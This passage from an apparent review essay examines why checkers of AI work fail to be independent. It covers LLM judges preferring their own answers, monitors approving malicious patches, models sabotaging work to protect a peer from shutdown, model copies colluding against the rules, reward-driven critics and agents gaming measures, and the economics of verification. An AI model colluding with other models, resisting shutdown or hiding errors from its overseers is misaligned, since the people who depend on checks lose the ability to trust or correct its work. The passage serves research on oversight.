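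Goel and colleagues warn that if the trend continues, panels of AI judges will become less independent. Flat similarity across several generations of leading models would count against this forecast, if the models were tested on newly written questions whose difficulty researchers had measured without using the models' answers.

### When a model checks its own work

Earlier studies found that a model choosing between two answers often prefers its own, even when the other is better. But a model that can't answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's wrong answer to the same question. When they repeated experiments from four earlier papers with this comparison, only about half of the results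 remained statistically significant.

Their results for the Qwen 2.5 models on open-ended requests are especially relevant because these models differ mainly in size. A panel of three other models judged which answer was worse.

| Parameters | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50% | 0 |
| 1.5 billion | 49% | 0 |
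| 3 billion | 41% | −2 |
| 7 billion | 38% | 5 |
| 14 billion | 25% | 9 |
| 32 billion | 22% | 12 |

Larger models chose their own worse answers less often, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes came from genuine self-preference. So the larger models were better judges overall but less impartial about their own work. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) also found more harmful self-preference in more capable models, and linked it to their greater ability to recognise their own output.

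A model's rating of an action can also depend on where the action appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code patches and other actions, both in the conversation where the model had just produced them and in a new conversation where a user presented them. In one coding test, models rated a working patch above a faulty one 99% of the time in new conversations. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated a patch in the same reply, mainly because faulty patches received higher ratings. In another test, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code files.

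Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to the bias. The bias was much weaker for actions that other models or people had produced, so a developer who tests a monitor on prepared examples may overestimate how well it works. Longer reasoning did not consistently help. The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation, which makes the check more independent without changing the model.

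### Checkers that gain by passing bad work

A checker that benefits from passing a bad output is not independent, even if it makes completely different mistakes from the generator. Economists studied this problem long before anyone used AI models as supervisors. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1986) treated an organisation as a chain in which an owner relies on a supervisor to report on a worker. Tirole argued in the 1985 working paper that coalitions within such a chain can considerably reduce both supervision and communication.

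Suppose a bad report would cost the worker $100. The worker would pay up to $100 to suppress it, so the owner may have to offer the supervisor at least that much for an honest report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a second kind of bribe, which the worker pays in advance so that the supervisor doesn't monitor at all.

This can happen between AI models without any exchange of money. If a developer rewards a coding agent and its reviewer whenever they finish a job, both gain when the reviewer passes a faulty function. Rewarding the reviewer for every error it reports creates the opposite problem, as Kenton and colleagues found when their critic learned to attack correct solutions.

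Models might also protect each other without any such reward. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that leading models acted without being asked to keep another model from being shut down, sometimes by deliberately putting errors in their work. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that models may be copying a human tendency to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A checker might therefore leave out problems if reporting them could lead to the generator's shutdown. The experiments don't establish that this happens in routine reviews, where no model's survival is at stake.

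Copies of a model can even coordinate without arranging it. In *More than Independent* (2026), the rules forbade players to share quiz answers, but copies of one model often shared them anyway by guessing the same page titles on a shared wiki, without knowing that the other players were copies. Collusion increased with group size but not with model capability, and mixed groups colluded less than the average for single-model groups. Using different models as generator and checker can therefore reduce this kind of coordination as well as shared mistakes.

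### Where a second checker helped, and where it did not

An agent that updates a customer's account, adds a note and emails the owner can get every step wrong if it starts with the wrong account. In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) planted such an error at the start of similar jobs and counted the wrong actions that followed. They ran 160 jobs on each of eight models.

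| Safeguard | Wrong actions | Unnecessary questions to the user | Jobs with every step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Agent keeps using the first account it identified | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0% |
| Same model rereads the original instruction | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| Small separate model rereads the original instruction | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |

The separate model, Amazon's Nova Micro, cut wrong actions by 79%, even though most of the agents it checked were larger. But a second call to the agent's own model cut them by 71%, so most of the benefit came from going back to the original instruction. Nova Micro was also one of the eight agents, and when it checked itself this way, its wrong actions fell from 208 to 1. A checker with the same weights as the agent can be quite independent of an error if it doesn't rely on the note that contains the error.

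However, the check also led agents to ask far more unnecessary questions, and it lowered the share of jobs with every step right by four percentage points. The check may still be worthwhile when a wrong action is hard to undo, but less so when a user can easily correct the mistake.

Repeating one model's check improves accuracy less than adding the same number of independent checks would, because repetition averages out random variation but can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to compare several attempts at a task and choose the best, which improved results in programming, robotics and medicine. On command-line programming tasks, the verifier ranked the successful attempt above a failed one 74.7% of the time after one evaluation and 77.4% after sixteen. If the sixteen evaluations had been independent, a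 majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

A checker can also do harm if the reader trusts its report too easily. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, tested whether six models could settle disagreements between an assistant and a checker. In one example, a patient takes 20 mg of a drug and used to take 15 mg. The assistant proposes 25 mg, with a return to 20 mg if there are side effects. The checker wrongly objects that the patient's form lists the "previous dose" as 15 mg. In other versions, the assistant makes this mistake and the checker is right to object.

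The score averaged how often a model upheld correct objections and how often it dismissed mistaken ones, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 16% without reasoning and 94% at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 94% at every setting. More computation per answer can therefore make an overseer much better at using a checker, although some models do well with little of it. Ekekezie wrote the disagreements in advance, based on ten examples, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real checkers make such mistakes.

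### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Even a good verifier helps only if someone pays to use it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the cost of automating a task, c_A, falls rapidly as computation gets cheaper and recorded knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result, c_H, can't fall as fast because it depends on people's time and experience. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify is the measurability gap, Δm. It determines s_v, the share of the agents' work that people can verify. The two costs divide tasks into four groups:

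| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

An example shows why companies might enter the Runaway Risk Zone. Suppose an agent writes a program for $1, and the program is worth $100 if it works. One program in five is faulty and does $400 of damage, of which the company pays only $50. Without review, the company gains an average of $69 per program, but the average program loses $1 once the damage to everyone else is included. A reviewer who charges $60 per program and catches every fault would raise the average net value to $19. The company would still prefer to skip the review, because it gains $69 per program without it and only $19 with it. Catalini and colleagues call the harm that such companies pass on to others a "Trojan Horse"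 externality, X_A.

If an equally good verifier cost $5, the company would use it voluntarily because it would gain $74 by doing so. Making the company pay for all the damage would also work, since it would then lose money on unreviewed programs.

The model has two possible outcomes. In the Hollow Economy, measured output grows quickly while its usefulness collapses, because agents satisfy what people measure rather than what they want. In the Augmented Economy, verification grows along with automation, and cheap automation leads to more discovery and experimentation. Catalini and colleagues expect added verification to increase the share of agents' work that is useful, and they recommend better monitoring tools, reliable reference data and stricter liability. They don't expect AI checkers to close the gap by themselves, because shared blind spots would create false confidence.

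They also expect the supply of human verifiers to shrink. Junior staff lose the routine work that would have made them experts, and experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

This is a different mechanism from a reviewer overlooking more errors in each output. If people check a share v of the work and miss a share m of the errors in what they check, the overall miss rate is

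1 − v × (1 − m)

With m fixed at 20%, reducing v from 100% to 25% raises the overall miss rate from 20% to 80%. Here scaling means that agents do more work, and the miss rate would rise even if the generator's errors became no subtler.

The prediction of a widening gap would be wrong if verification became cheaper as fast as automation did. Proof assistants may already have made this happen in parts of mathematics. Experts could test the warning about AI checkers by examining random samples of accepted work. The warning would be weakened if a separate model caught as many errors as an experienced person, and kept doing so as generators improved. The Hollow Economy prediction is harder to test, because much of the damage would be in things nobody measures. The damage might show up later in accidents, insurance claims or the cost of repairing old work. If these stayed low for years while people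 checked a shrinking share of agents' work, the prediction would look doubtful.

### Separate channels and outside auditors

Eckert predicts that if engagement and transparency compete because they share one output channel, a three-party design that gives each its own channel should stop transparency from falling as developers train harder for engagement. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, one with a single channel and one with two, using the same engagement reward and total output length. Researchers could then change something in the prompt, such as the user's stated opinion, and measure how well readers can tell whether it affected the answer. The results would count against Eckert if transparency fell equally in both copies, or if it didn't fall in the single-channel copy.

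In the Google DeepMind experiment, the model mentioned fewer of its hacks only when the grader could see its reasoning. This result supports keeping some text out of the reward, but that argument doesn't depend on Eckert's theorem.

Proposals for outside auditors extend third-party checking to a whole company. An auditor would examine how a developer tests and monitors its models, and could look at evidence that the developer's users never see. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research played a similar role after the Hugging Face breach. Proponents hope that audited developers will discover more of their failures, and sooner.

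Being outside the company doesn't make an auditor independent in either sense. An auditor who relies on the developer's own tests will miss whatever those tests miss. An auditor whom the developer selects and pays may hesitate to report bad news, much like the supervisor in Tirole's theory. An insurer has a better incentive, because it loses money if it passes bad work, and Catalini and colleagues expect insuring the output of AI agents to become a valuable business. But an insurer has little reason to look for harm that nobody can trace to its client.

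Researchers could test auditors by giving them systems with faults the researchers already know about. If auditors found no more of these faults than the developer's own staff, that would weaken the case for hiring them. If auditors chosen by the developer found as many faults as auditors assigned by someone else, who pays the auditors would matter less than the theory of collusion suggests.

Auditors can also check a random sample of the outputs that a developer's reviewers have accepted. But they may not recognise errors in that sample if they use the same model as the reviewers.
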